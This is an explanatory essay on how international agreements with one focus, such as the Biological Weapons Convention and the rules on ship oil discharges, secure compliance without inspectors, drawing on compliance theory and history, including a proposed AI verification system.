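# How single-risk international agreements secure compliance without a central verifier, and what carries over to AI

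## Agreements without an inspector, and why states might keep them

A single-risk agreement is an international agreement, binding or not, that covers one hazard or one kind of conduct. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons, for example, and separate treaties cover oil discharged from ships, landmines, and the chemicals that thin the ozone layer. Many single-risk agreements rely on self-reporting, in which each party has a duty to declare its own conduct, data or incidents, and the other parties must decide how far to believe the declaration.

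Such agreements usually lack a central verifier, meaning an international body with the right to check states' conduct itself, by inspection or measurement. The International Atomic Energy Agency has that right and sends inspectors into the nuclear facilities of states that have renounced nuclear weapons, to confirm that no material has gone into a bomb programme. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects the chemical plants and weapons stores that its members declare, and a member that suspects another can request an inspection at short notice. These two bodies are unusual. In *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, a study of who monitors compliance under different treaties, Dai (2002) observes that outside a few large and strong regimes, treaty organisations rarely gather evidence of non-compliance entirely on their own.

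Lawyers call it a piecemeal approach when states address a larger problem through separate agreements of this sort. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, define it more exactly as regulating one isolated part of the problem, as it stands during negotiations, without setting up a mechanism for adding further agreements. A framework convention, by contrast, sets general duties first and leaves specific rules to later protocols. Villalobos and Maas find that many proposed AI treaties are isolated ones, such as a ban on autonomous weapons or a moratorium on one type of system. Anyone who drafts such a treaty faces the old question of why a state would keep a promise that nobody has the right to check.

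States can comply with an agreement without solving the problem it addresses. Compliance is conduct that matches what the agreement requires, whether or not the agreement caused it. Effectiveness is the change in conduct or harm that the agreement causes. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the whaling convention, whose parties kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high. Conversely, a state that cuts a pollutant by 20 per cent under a treaty that requires 30 is in breach, but it may have cut far more than it would have without the treaty. Chayes and Chayes think compliance can still serve as a rough first proxy for effectiveness. That seems fair only if states would have behaved differently without the treaty, and whether they would have is the main thing that scholars of compliance dispute.

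### Why states leave the verifier out

Money is one reason some agreements have no inspector. Governments have many tasks and limited staff, and Dai argues that they look for somebody who will notice violations at little extra cost. An exporting firm, for example, notices a foreign import barrier at once and has a strong motive to complain, so trade agreements can do without inspectors. Cost matters much less in arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that inspectors typically cost almost nothing compared with an arms race or a war.

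Sovereignty is another reason agreements lack inspectors. International law binds a state only with its own consent, so inspectors can go only where that state lets them. The governments that others most want to inspect can therefore refuse. Some governments also don't want violations to be discovered. Dai notes that the victims of a human rights violation are usually the violating government's own citizens, and most human rights treaty bodies do little more than collect governments' reports on themselves. In environmental treaties, a government may want to protect its people from foreign pollution but also spare its own industry the expense of complying.

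Coe and Vaynman explain why even a government that intends to comply might limit inspection. In their model, state B might arm in secret, and state A might respond with sanctions, an arms build-up of its own or an attack. They can instead agree that B stays unarmed and A gives B better terms on whatever they are disputing. A will trust this bargain only if its chance of detecting a secret programme reaches some minimum. B can raise that chance by opening its territory, but the access that lets A check for forbidden weapons may also show A where B's other forces are weak, which bases to strike or which officers might join a coup. Beyond a certain level of openness, A would do better to exploit this information than to keep the bargain. Inspection must therefore reveal enough to assure A without putting B in danger. Suppose A needs a 60 per cent chance of detection, but any access that gives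 more than 45 per cent exposes B to attack. No inspection scheme can then satisfy both. If B were safe up to 70 per cent, any scheme that gave A a 60 to 70 per cent chance would work.

This is the transparency–security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman prove that if openness carried no military risk, the two states in their model could always reach a deal. However great B's temptation to cheat, B could dispel all suspicion by opening up further.

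Their leading case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, partly because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq also had other motives for keeping inspectors at a distance, since it had hidden most of its biological programme for years after the war and planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. But the fear of espionage appears to have been real, and it left other governments unable to tell whether Iraq had disarmed.

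When inspection is too dangerous, states can limit things they can watch from outside. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal. States verify compliance using spies, intercepted communications and national technical means, the diplomatic term for a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites and seismic stations. Most Cold War arms agreements between the superpowers were closed deals. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman say this was because espionage could reliably verify naval limits.

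The naval record suggests that "reliably" is too strong. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, count the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 among the most ambitious arms agreements and also the most violated. The treaty allowed conversions to aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers Lexington and Saratoga were closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by a fifth. According to one historian, the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Both readings may hold, since a naval attaché can count battleships more easily than he can weigh them. If so, outside observation would work well for coarse limits, such as the number of ships, but badly for fine ones, such as their tonnage.

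It also works badly on things that look civilian. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit in a closed deal than cyber weapons of similar impact, because a warship is large and nobody mistakes it for a civilian object. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) start from the observation that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so states that want to curb military uses are wary of rules that would also restrict civilian ones.

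### The compliance condition

A state that decides coolly whether to cheat will compare what it gains with what it risks. Call the gain from cheating g, the chance of being caught p, and the loss that follows if it is caught L. The state complies when

g < p × L.

If a state gains g = 4 from cheating and loses L = 10 if caught, measured in the same unit, the chance of detection p must exceed 4/10, or 0.4, to deter it. At p = 0.3, the expected loss is only 3, so the state is better off cheating. Raising p to 0.5 increases the expected loss to 5, which is more than the gain.

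The formula does not require a central verifier, which is only one way to raise p. Outside observers such as satellites, rival firms, campaign groups and officials who board ships in port raise it too. If they lift p from 0.3 to 0.5, the state in the example decides to comply. Penalties raise L. Doubling the loss to 20 lowers the threshold to 0.2, so a state that others would catch three times in ten now complies, even though monitoring has not improved. Aid and technical standards lower g. Much of the gain from cheating is the expense it avoids. If foreign money covers half of that expense, or if a standard builds the safeguard into equipment that the state must buy anyway, g might fall from 4 to 2. With L at its original 10, the threshold would again be 0.2.

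Coe and Vaynman derive a fuller version for arms control. Their condition for a closed deal is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].

The right-hand side is g. A secret programme costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If it succeeds, the cheat gets the value of being armed, W, instead of the value it would have under punishment, V. The factor δ discounts the future. On the left, the square bracket is p. A programme that succeeds reveals itself, and one that has not yet succeeded is discovered with probability τ. If λ is 0.1, an overall chance of discovery of 0.4 requires a τ of one third, because 0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.4. The remaining term, S, is the total value the deal creates beyond what the two sides would have if it collapsed, and once discounted it corresponds to L. The other side can threaten to withdraw at most that much, so members have little to lose by cheating on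 an agreement that is worth little to them.

In practice, L depends on whether other states respond to a violation, and better monitoring does little to make up for an unwillingness to respond. In the naval case, Downs and colleagues report, domestic politics in the United States held back a response even to violations that American officials knew about. If a penalty would impose a loss of 20 on the cheat but other states would apply it only a quarter of the time, L is effectively 5, and with g at 4 the chance of detection has to exceed 0.8 to deter cheating.

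### Four accounts of why states comply

Chayes and Chayes doubt that most breaches begin with a state choosing whether to cheat, which is the situation the condition describes. They assume that states have a general tendency to comply. They acknowledge that this is hard to test, since it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They give three reasons for the assumption: officials save effort by following an existing rule, governments spend years shaping a treaty to suit their interests before they sign it, and an official who proposes open violation will find it hard to persuade his own bureaucracy.

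Chayes and Chayes usually attribute states' failures to comply to causes other than bad faith. Treaty language can be unclear. World trade rules forbade import quotas, for instance, so American lawyers devised an arrangement under which Japanese steelmakers "volunteered" to limit their sales, and whether that broke the rules was open to argument. States may also lack the capacity to comply. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations and cars, it needs laws, technical staff and money. Large changes also take time, so judging compliance in the early years can be misleading.

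This account, which Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, favours clearer rules, help with settling disputes, technical and financial aid, and more transparency. Chayes and Chayes describe states' record of filing required reports as generally disappointing, and attribute this to low priority or weak administration. A missing report is therefore poor evidence of cheating. If the other parties have only reports to rely on, they cannot easily tell whether a state that fails to file is overworked or dishonest.

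Downs and colleagues, the main proponents of what is now known as the enforcement school, accept that treaties achieve high compliance with little enforcement. But they argue that a high rate of compliance cannot on its own show that enforcement is unnecessary, because states choose which treaties to make and tend to join those they would have obeyed anyway. They illustrate this selection problem with a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, finds equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals switched to easier pieces.

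They argue that what matters is the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries each start with a tariff of 100 per cent. To sustain a 5 per cent cut, each needs to threaten only two periods of retaliation. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even a threat to retaliate for ever can support a cut of no more than about 37 per cent (with future payoffs discounted at 5 per cent a period). In the compliance condition, a shallow treaty has a g close to zero, so almost any p and L will sustain it, and its success is not evidence that a treaty with a g of 4 would also hold.

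The historical evidence gives this argument considerable support. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing level, and the second would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. In trade, where commitments did deepen, enforcement also became stronger. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, an accused state could block a ruling against it, and members authorised sanctions only once. Under the World Trade Organization, a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it.

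Some deep treaties fit less well with the theory that deep agreements need enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that the agreements on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms reductions made large cuts with no provisions for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet system was falling apart, so nobody can say what Moscow would have done otherwise. That may be right, but if analysts can reclassify every deep treaty that lacks enforcement as shallow, no case could count against the theory. The selection problem is better read as a warning about what compliance figures can prove than as a demonstration that deep agreements always need punishment.

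One episode offers some support to both schools. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, some seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of the national territory. Chayes and Chayes stress that the treaty survived, that the United States never seriously pursued withdrawal, and that after years of talks the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. But they also record that the United States had tied progress on future arms agreements to the outcome, which was a penalty imposed through diplomacy outside the treaty.

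Explanations based on reciprocity and reputation, which the legal scholar Andrew Guzman has developed into a general theory of international law, rely on such informal penalties. When a state breaks an agreement, other parties stop keeping it towards that state (reciprocity) and become slower to trust the state in later deals (reputation). Both responses raise L without a court or inspector. The managerial school objects that reciprocity is poorly targeted in a treaty with many members, because a state that retaliates by breaking the rules itself hurts everyone who complied. Reciprocity also makes no sense for some hazards. If one country conceals an epidemic, its neighbours gain nothing by concealing theirs. Reputation is weak as an explanation because, once a good name counts among a state's interests, nearly any act of compliance can be explained as self-interest. Chayes and Chayes remark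 that the theory then loses much of its power.

Neither mechanism can start until somebody knows about the breach. Dai finds that who detects it depends on whether governments want to protect the victims and whether the victims can tell for themselves that a breach has occurred and who committed it.

| Do governments want to protect the victims? | Can the victims easily spot the breach? | Who monitors, according to Dai | Example |
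|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The treaty organisation | Nuclear non-proliferation |
| Yes | Yes | Victims, through their governments | Trade |
| No | Yes | Victims and campaign groups | Human rights |
| No | No | Campaign groups | Many environmental treaties |

In the lower half of the table, private groups do the monitoring that governments will not. They raise p by finding violations, and they may also raise L, since a government can lose support at home when its own citizens catch it breaking an agreement. But a victim who reports abuse may suffer more of it, and a firm that pays to document an illegal trade barrier also benefits its competitors. Campaign groups partly avoid the second problem because publicity brings them members and income.

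Such pressure probably affects some kinds of state more than others. In a review of research on compliance, the political scientist Beth Simmons notes that theories linking compliance to a country's form of government often draw on something deeper, the role of liberal principles and beliefs. Chayes and Chayes think it is unclear whether democracies are more law-abiding. It seems safer to claim only that a government that can silence its press and campaigners has less to fear from them, whatever agreements it has signed.

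Weapons are the hard case for this scheme. A secret arsenal harms nobody until someone uses it, so there are no victims to raise the alarm, yet the states at risk very much want to know whether it exists. Dai's reasoning suggests that states would create a strong inspectorate, as they did in the nuclear field. They have never created one for germ weapons. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off suggests that wanting to know may not be enough, because the laboratories an inspector would need to enter can hold secrets unrelated to weapons.

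## The Biological Weapons Convention: declarations that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. It has 189 parties, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has no organisation to carry it out. In a background paper for a UN conference on the Middle East, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025) describes its job as mainly administrative. Its four staff in Geneva support meetings and circulate the parties' paperwork.

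### A ban by purpose, and two ways to complain

Article I bans germs and toxins according to what a state wants them for. A party may not make, acquire or keep them in kinds or amounts that protective, medical or other peaceful work cannot justify, and it may not have equipment for delivering them as weapons. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. Under it, a laboratory may keep a few grams of anthrax to test a vaccine, but not a tonne. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a meeting report by the analyst Richard Guthrie, points out that the criterion keeps the ban up to date, since it also covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. But it makes the ban harder to check than the naval limits of the 1920s, when attachés could count battleships, because someone who finds a fermenter full of bacteria learns little until he knows why it is there.

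A state that suspects another of breaking the convention can use two procedures. Article V obliges parties to consult one another about any problem, and later conferences added the right to demand a formal meeting of all parties. Article VI allows a party to complain to the Security Council, which may investigate, but any permanent member can veto an investigation of itself or an ally.

In 1997 Cuba became the first country to demand a formal meeting. It alleged that an American aircraft had released *Thrips palmi*, an insect that destroys crops, over the province of Matanzas in October 1996. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to make himself visible to a Cuban airliner. The parties met in Geneva in August, and a small group under a British chairman then gathered written comments from a dozen governments. In December the chairman reported that the group could not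 reach a definite conclusion because of the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time.

In 2022, some months after invading Ukraine, Russia used both articles to allege that the United States was running military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine answered that the laboratories did public health work and that American money helped keep their pathogens secure. A formal meeting in September ended without agreement. Russia then made the first complaint ever under Article VI and asked the Security Council to set up a commission to investigate. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes to pass, and any of its three opponents could have vetoed it even if it had received them.

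Most governments doubted both complaints, but neither procedure could prove the charge false. An accuser therefore risks little, and an innocent state has no recognised way to clear itself. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that means to comply can dispel suspicion by allowing inspection, but the convention has no inspectors.

### The Soviet programme

The worst known breach began before the treaty took effect. In 1973 the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that supposedly made civilian vaccines and drugs. Two years later it ratified the convention, for which it was one of three depositaries, the governments that hold the official texts. Within Biopreparat and in separate military laboratories, tens of thousands of people worked on weapons that used anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Vaccine production was a suitable cover because the convention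 bans work according to its purpose, and much of the equipment would have been legitimate in a real vaccine plant.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax occurs naturally in the region's livestock, and Western experts disagreed for more than a decade about whether to believe the Soviet explanation. Matthew Meselson and colleagues settled the matter in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) by showing that the deaths followed the wind, a pattern that contaminated meat would not have produced. They interviewed survivors and relatives of the dead and mapped where the victims had been. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran south-east from the compound.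 Farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away, and the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April.

Other governments learned how large the programme was from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States privately confronted Mikhail Gorbachev's government, and their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-in-command, left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme and ordered an end to it, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits to civilian sites took place in 1993 and 1994, but the arrangement broke down before any foreign team had entered Russia's military biological laboratories.

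The Sverdlovsk deaths raised the compliance condition's p, the chance of being caught, well above zero. The programme still grew through the 1980s because L, the loss from being caught, stayed small. No party took the case to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Effective pressure eventually came from outside the treaty, when defectors gave detailed evidence to governments whose goodwill Gorbachev and Yeltsin badly wanted. American secrecy may also have contributed to the breach. Alibek later wrote that he had believed the Americans were also cheating until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991.

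### What the annual declarations ask

In 1986, with Sverdlovsk still unexplained, the parties agreed to exchange yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The Soviet Union took part from the first round, in 1987, but left its weapons programme out of its declarations.

The forms are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. The parties expanded them in 1991 and last changed them in 2011, when they dropped a form on contacts between scientists. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), asked 53 people who work on the convention how useful the declarations are. The table shows some of their remarks next to the form each one is about.

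| Form | What it asks for | Remarks from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Research centres and laboratories | Much important work takes place at lower safety levels, which the form may miss |
| A, part 2 | Biological defence programmes | States differ over what counts as defence |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | Online services report outbreaks sooner |
| C | Scientific publications | Public databases already list most of them |
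| E | Laws and regulations | A list of laws does not show how a state applies them |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | Some states check how others describe this history |
| G | Vaccine factories | Modern supply chains have made the information less telling |

All parties can read every declaration, but outsiders can read only those a government agrees to publish. After removing duplicates, Shearer and colleagues count 104 declarations for 2023, of which 31 were public.

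More states now submit declarations than before. Until 2021, fewer than half of the parties had done so in any year. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 declarations in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 101 by 11 August 2025. By 12 September 2025, the BWC Implementation Support Unit had received 108, from 57 per cent of the parties.

### Why the declarations inspire little confidence

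Shearer and colleagues held 37 interviews between May 2023 and January 2024, with 38 people from national delegations and 15 independent experts. They had invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries, and those who accepted came from 24 countries. Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with states that file regularly and only two with states that have filed rarely or never. The study is therefore better evidence of what the declarations do for their users than of why so many governments ignore them.

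The interviewees disagreed about whether states have to file declarations. The treaty doesn't mention them, and the conference that created them called them politically binding, which some delegations take to mean mandatory and others voluntary. The work involved also matters, particularly the first time, when officials have to find out which ministries, universities and companies do relevant work. States that file once often keep filing. Of the 128 states that first filed in 2020 or earlier, 88 filed in at least half of the years that followed. This supports Chayes and Chayes's view that missing reports usually reflect weak administration. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) records that Bhutan, in a debate in August 2025, likewise blamed a shortage of resources rather than a lack of political will.

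The more serious complaint is that states leave things out. Interviewees thought governments were unlikely to disclose anything incriminating, or much that others couldn't already find elsewhere. Honest mistakes and differing definitions also create gaps, which readers can't distinguish from concealment. No one is assigned to check the declarations, and the support unit, which publishes statistics on who has filed, has neither the staff nor the authority to analyse the contents. States can file in any of six languages, and one interviewee recalled an estimate that translating everything by hand would cost about a million dollars a year, nearly half the convention's annual budget. A new website offers automatic translation, but only for the public declarations, because it relies on outside software.

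A government that finds something odd in another state's declaration can write to that state, but few delegations reported having done so. Several interviewees wanted a friendly routine for asking questions, less formal than Article V, but some worried that states would see it as an audit and stop filing. The low value of the exchange is also self-perpetuating, since officials see little reason to work on forms that few people read, and each missing declaration makes the rest less useful.

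Shearer and colleagues conclude that the declarations have done little to increase confidence in compliance. But many delegations valued compiling them, because they learned which laboratories their own country had, made contact with the people who ran those laboratories, and found gaps in their country's laws.

### Does self-reporting ever change conduct?

Human rights treaties provide the best statistical test of whether self-reports achieve anything, because they too rely on governments to report on themselves, and other people keep independent records of abuse. An early study, Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), compared 166 countries over nearly forty years and found that those that had ratified a treaty often behaved no better than those that had not, and sometimes worse. She partly blamed weak monitoring, which lets a government collect praise for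 joining even if it does little to comply.

While Hathaway tested the effect of ratification, Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons tested the effect of reporting in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), using the Convention against Torture. Parties to that treaty must submit a report every four years. Ten independent experts read it, question the government's representatives in public and publish recommendations. Creamer and Simmons used statistical models to compare states' reporting records with how widespread torture was in each country, and found that reporting was associated with less torture. They also looked for evidence of how reporting might have this effect, and found that campaign groups sent in their own reports, newspapers covered the reviews and legislators took up the subject.

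A later article, *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020), documents four ways that reporting under several treaties can improve conduct. First, officials who take part absorb the treaty's standards. Second, they learn what is happening in their own country and how to fix problems. Third, citizens and campaigners use the review to press for change. Fourth, the expert committees gradually work out in detail what the treaty requires.

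The statistics show an association, and the selection problem that Downs and colleagues raised applies to it. A government that reports on time and answers questions may already have decided to reduce torture. Models can adjust for a country's wealth or form of government but only imperfectly for its intentions. The evidence of press coverage and lobbying makes a causal effect more plausible, because it shows that people at home use the review. On balance, the findings support the claim that self-reports can help when independent experts examine them in public and people at home care about the answers.

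The Biological Weapons Convention has no expert committee, no public questioning and no recommendations to judge the next report against. Campaign groups cannot dispute a declaration they are not allowed to read. Even if every declaration were public, a secret weapons programme seldom has victims who could raise the alarm. There were victims at Sverdlovsk, but the government could ignore their families.

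Only the second route, learning, clearly operates under the convention. Delegations were describing it when they said they valued compiling their returns. Learning can help a government that wants to comply find a poorly guarded laboratory or a missing law, but it does nothing to stop a government from knowingly hiding a violation.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

The parties tried to add a verifier. From 1995, a negotiating body called the Ad Hoc Group worked on a protocol that would have made declarations compulsory, sent staff of a new organisation to visit declared sites, and allowed investigations of suspected breaches. By spring 2001, the group's chairman had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages.

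In July the United States rejected it. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat, who would leave the relevant site off the list, and that the visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American biological defence. Because the group worked by consensus, this ended the negotiations. CBW Events (2025) notes that some delegates wanted to continue and could have done so without the consensus rule.

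In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported some of the defence secrets. American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and assembled a small germ factory from commercially available parts, to find out what an enemy could do. Officials told the newspaper that keeping such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. Lawyers still argue whether the bomblet was legal, because Article I permits defensive research on germs but bans weapons designed to deliver them.

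The episode closely fits Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off. The United States complained that the protocol would reveal too little to assure anyone of compliance, yet still more than was safe. The first complaint was partly right, because the convention bans work according to its purpose, and a few announced visits prove little about purpose. But assurance was a high standard to set. Visits that raised the chance of detection only modestly would still have made a cover like Biopreparat's harder to maintain, and would have given an innocent state evidence to cite when accused.

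### The working group of 2022 to 2026

Verification stayed off the agenda for 21 years. In 2022 the parties' five-yearly review conference created a working group on strengthening the convention. Verification is one of the group's seven topics, and this group too decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the second day of the August 2026 session delegates had formally agreed 90.6 per cent of the draft text. By the end of the week the figure was 93.5 per cent, including passages agreed only informally. The group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference will consider the outcome in 2027.

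The percentages may make the group look closer to success than it is. Each agreed passage depends on agreement to the whole, so if the report fails, no state has to stand by any part of it. The chairman also kept the hardest subjects, including trade sanctions and the role of consensus, out of the main debate for much of the week. Most important, a completed text would create no verification system, only a body to advise on science, another to arrange technical assistance, and a further working group to discuss verification.

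States disagree even about the terms of that discussion. Many hold that only legally binding verification can work, while the United States raised questions in August about the phrase "legally-binding". In February it had proposed that verification should cover only the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing stocks. Other delegations wanted verification to cover more of the treaty, in some cases including the promise of peaceful cooperation, which poorer states see as what they get in return. A Dutch-led compromise in August settled most of the wording on scope.

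A single government can hold up all of this. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two that had objected in the group's recent sessions. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) describes how the annual meeting of the parties opened and closed on the same day in December 2025 because Russia objected to its procedures. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that delegates from 119 countries could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told the group in August that he was optimistic about December but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

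### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, reports that the Kremlin's spokesman praised the idea at once. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urges other parties to spend less time on the proposal's details and more on using the political opening.

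*Biological weapons and health security threats*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that at the UN committee on disarmament, American diplomats invited other states to join the initiative. They also held an event alongside the December 2025 meeting in Geneva. An under secretary of state attended, which Guthrie took as a sign of high-level interest, but many aspects of the plan were still unresolved.

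Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system cannot supply a verification regime that the parties have not agreed to, though it could help them collect and compare the information they already share. That seems right, but the help might be modest. Software could translate all the declarations and flag changes from year to year, if states gave it access to the restricted ones. But it could analyse only what governments chose to declare, and it would have found little in the Soviet declarations of the late 1980s. Detecting a hidden programme would require other evidence, such as satellite images, purchasing records or disease data, and someone with the right to inspect the sites that evidence pointed to.

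### Has the norm held anyway?

Guthrie argues that the convention's critics overlook a success. Germ weapons have not spread the way many people feared fifty years ago, and he gives the convention a major part of the credit. SIPRI's chapter describes a strong norm that states have struggled to turn into effective institutions. No government today openly claims to have germ weapons or a right to them. Even the Soviet Union, which invested heavily in its programme, hid it behind civilian institutes and lied about the deaths it caused. Such secrecy makes a weapon less useful, because a government that has to conceal it cannot display it as a deterrent or openly train its army to use it.

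The selection problem makes it hard to say how much of this restraint the convention caused. The United States renounced germ weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw limited military use for germs, which act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side. For states that reasoned the same way, g was already small, and they might have forgone the weapons without a treaty. Governments that wanted the weapons are better evidence of the convention's effect. The Soviet Union built them while a party to the convention, and South Africa, also a party, ran a smaller secret programme in the 1980s.

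Nobody can be sure how many biological weapons programmes exist now. The biological section of the US State Department's yearly compliance report (2025) covers China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) states flatly that Russia and North Korea are known to have active offensive programmes. Both sources are American, and much of the evidence behind such claims is secret. Russia's past makes the charge against it easier to believe, but outsiders cannot test it because the military laboratories are closed to them.

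The evidence for the norm is therefore strongest for open possession and use in war, which other governments can see. It is weak for secret development, because a count of known breaches leaves out undiscovered ones. For about a decade after Sverdlovsk, until Pasechnik defected, such a count could have left out the largest germ weapons programme in history.

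## Oil pollution from ships: rules that make violations visible

Governments can avoid some of the problems they have with germ weapons by writing rules about things outsiders can see. They learned this from trying to stop oil tankers from polluting the sea. Their first rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge in mid-ocean, where nobody was watching, and tankers widely exceeded the limits. In the 1970s governments added rules about how tankers must be built, and nearly every owner complied, although the equipment cost millions of dollars per ship. Neither set of rules had a central verifier. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, hosts the negotiations but has no right to board ships.

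Most of the oil that ships put into the sea came from routine operation. After unloading, a tanker of the 1950s filled some of its empty cargo tanks with seawater as ballast, to keep the ship stable, and washed out the others. The water mixed with the oil clinging to the tank walls, and the captain emptied the mixture overboard before loading again. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts this residue at about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage. IMO's *MARPOL* (1998), a history of the rules, reprints an estimate that in 1979 ships released 1,243,000 tonnes of oil in routine operation and 257,000 in accidents.

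### Limits on what a captain may discharge

The first treaty, agreed in 1954, barred tankers from discharging water containing more than 100 parts per million of oil within fifty miles of a coast. Britain had wanted limits throughout the ocean, but Germany, the Netherlands and the United States thought regulation unnecessary or bad for their shipping. In 1962 governments extended the limit to the whole ocean for new tankers.

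Oil companies feared that expensive equipment rules would come next, and Shell promoted a cheaper method called load on top. The crew pumps the washings into one tank, waits for the oil to float, drains off the water underneath and loads the next cargo on top of what is left. This saves oil, but the water it releases normally contains more than 100 parts per million. The companies therefore pressed for different limits, and in 1969 governments agreed on three:

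- within fifty miles of land, a discharge may leave no visible trace of oil;
- farther out, a tanker may release no more than 60 litres of oil per mile;
- over a whole return voyage, it may release no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity.

For a tanker that carries 150,000 tons, the last limit is 10 tons. By Mitchell's figure of 0.4 per cent, the residue in its tanks would be 600 tons. The new limits took effect in 1978 and later became part of the treaty that replaced the 1954 convention.

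### Why so few captains paid for breaking the limits

Mitchell (1994) describes in *Regime design matters* how enforcement of these limits failed at almost every step. Captains had to note their discharges in a record book, but those who broke the limit had every reason to leave the entry out. Coastal states therefore relied on aircraft and patrol boats, which had to search enormous areas and often found a slick with no ship near it. Mitchell calls these "passive voice" violations, because officials could say only that a violation had been committed, not who had committed it. Even with a tanker in sight, they could seldom prove that it was releasing more than 60 litres a mile.

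A state with evidence of a discharge on the high seas had to send it to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. Many tankers rarely visited their flag state, and an owner who disliked its strictness could take his ships, and his fees, to another register. According to Mitchell, fewer than 15 per cent of the cases that other states referred to flag states between 1983 and 1990 ended in a fine. In their own waters, coastal and port states dropped 36 per cent of cases for lack of evidence. The average fine since 1975 had never exceeded $7,000. A tanker operator whom another state had caught and reported could therefore expect to pay about $1,000 (15 per cent of $7,000). Most discharges were never reported, so both p and L in the compliance condition were tiny.

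The limit on total discharge looked more promising because inspectors could check compliance in port. A tanker that arrived to load with spotless tanks had almost certainly dumped its residue on the way. But tankers load in oil-exporting countries, which had little interest in protecting other countries' beaches, and a port that inspected would have lost business to neighbouring ports that did not. An oil industry official told Mitchell that he knew of no prosecution under this rule.

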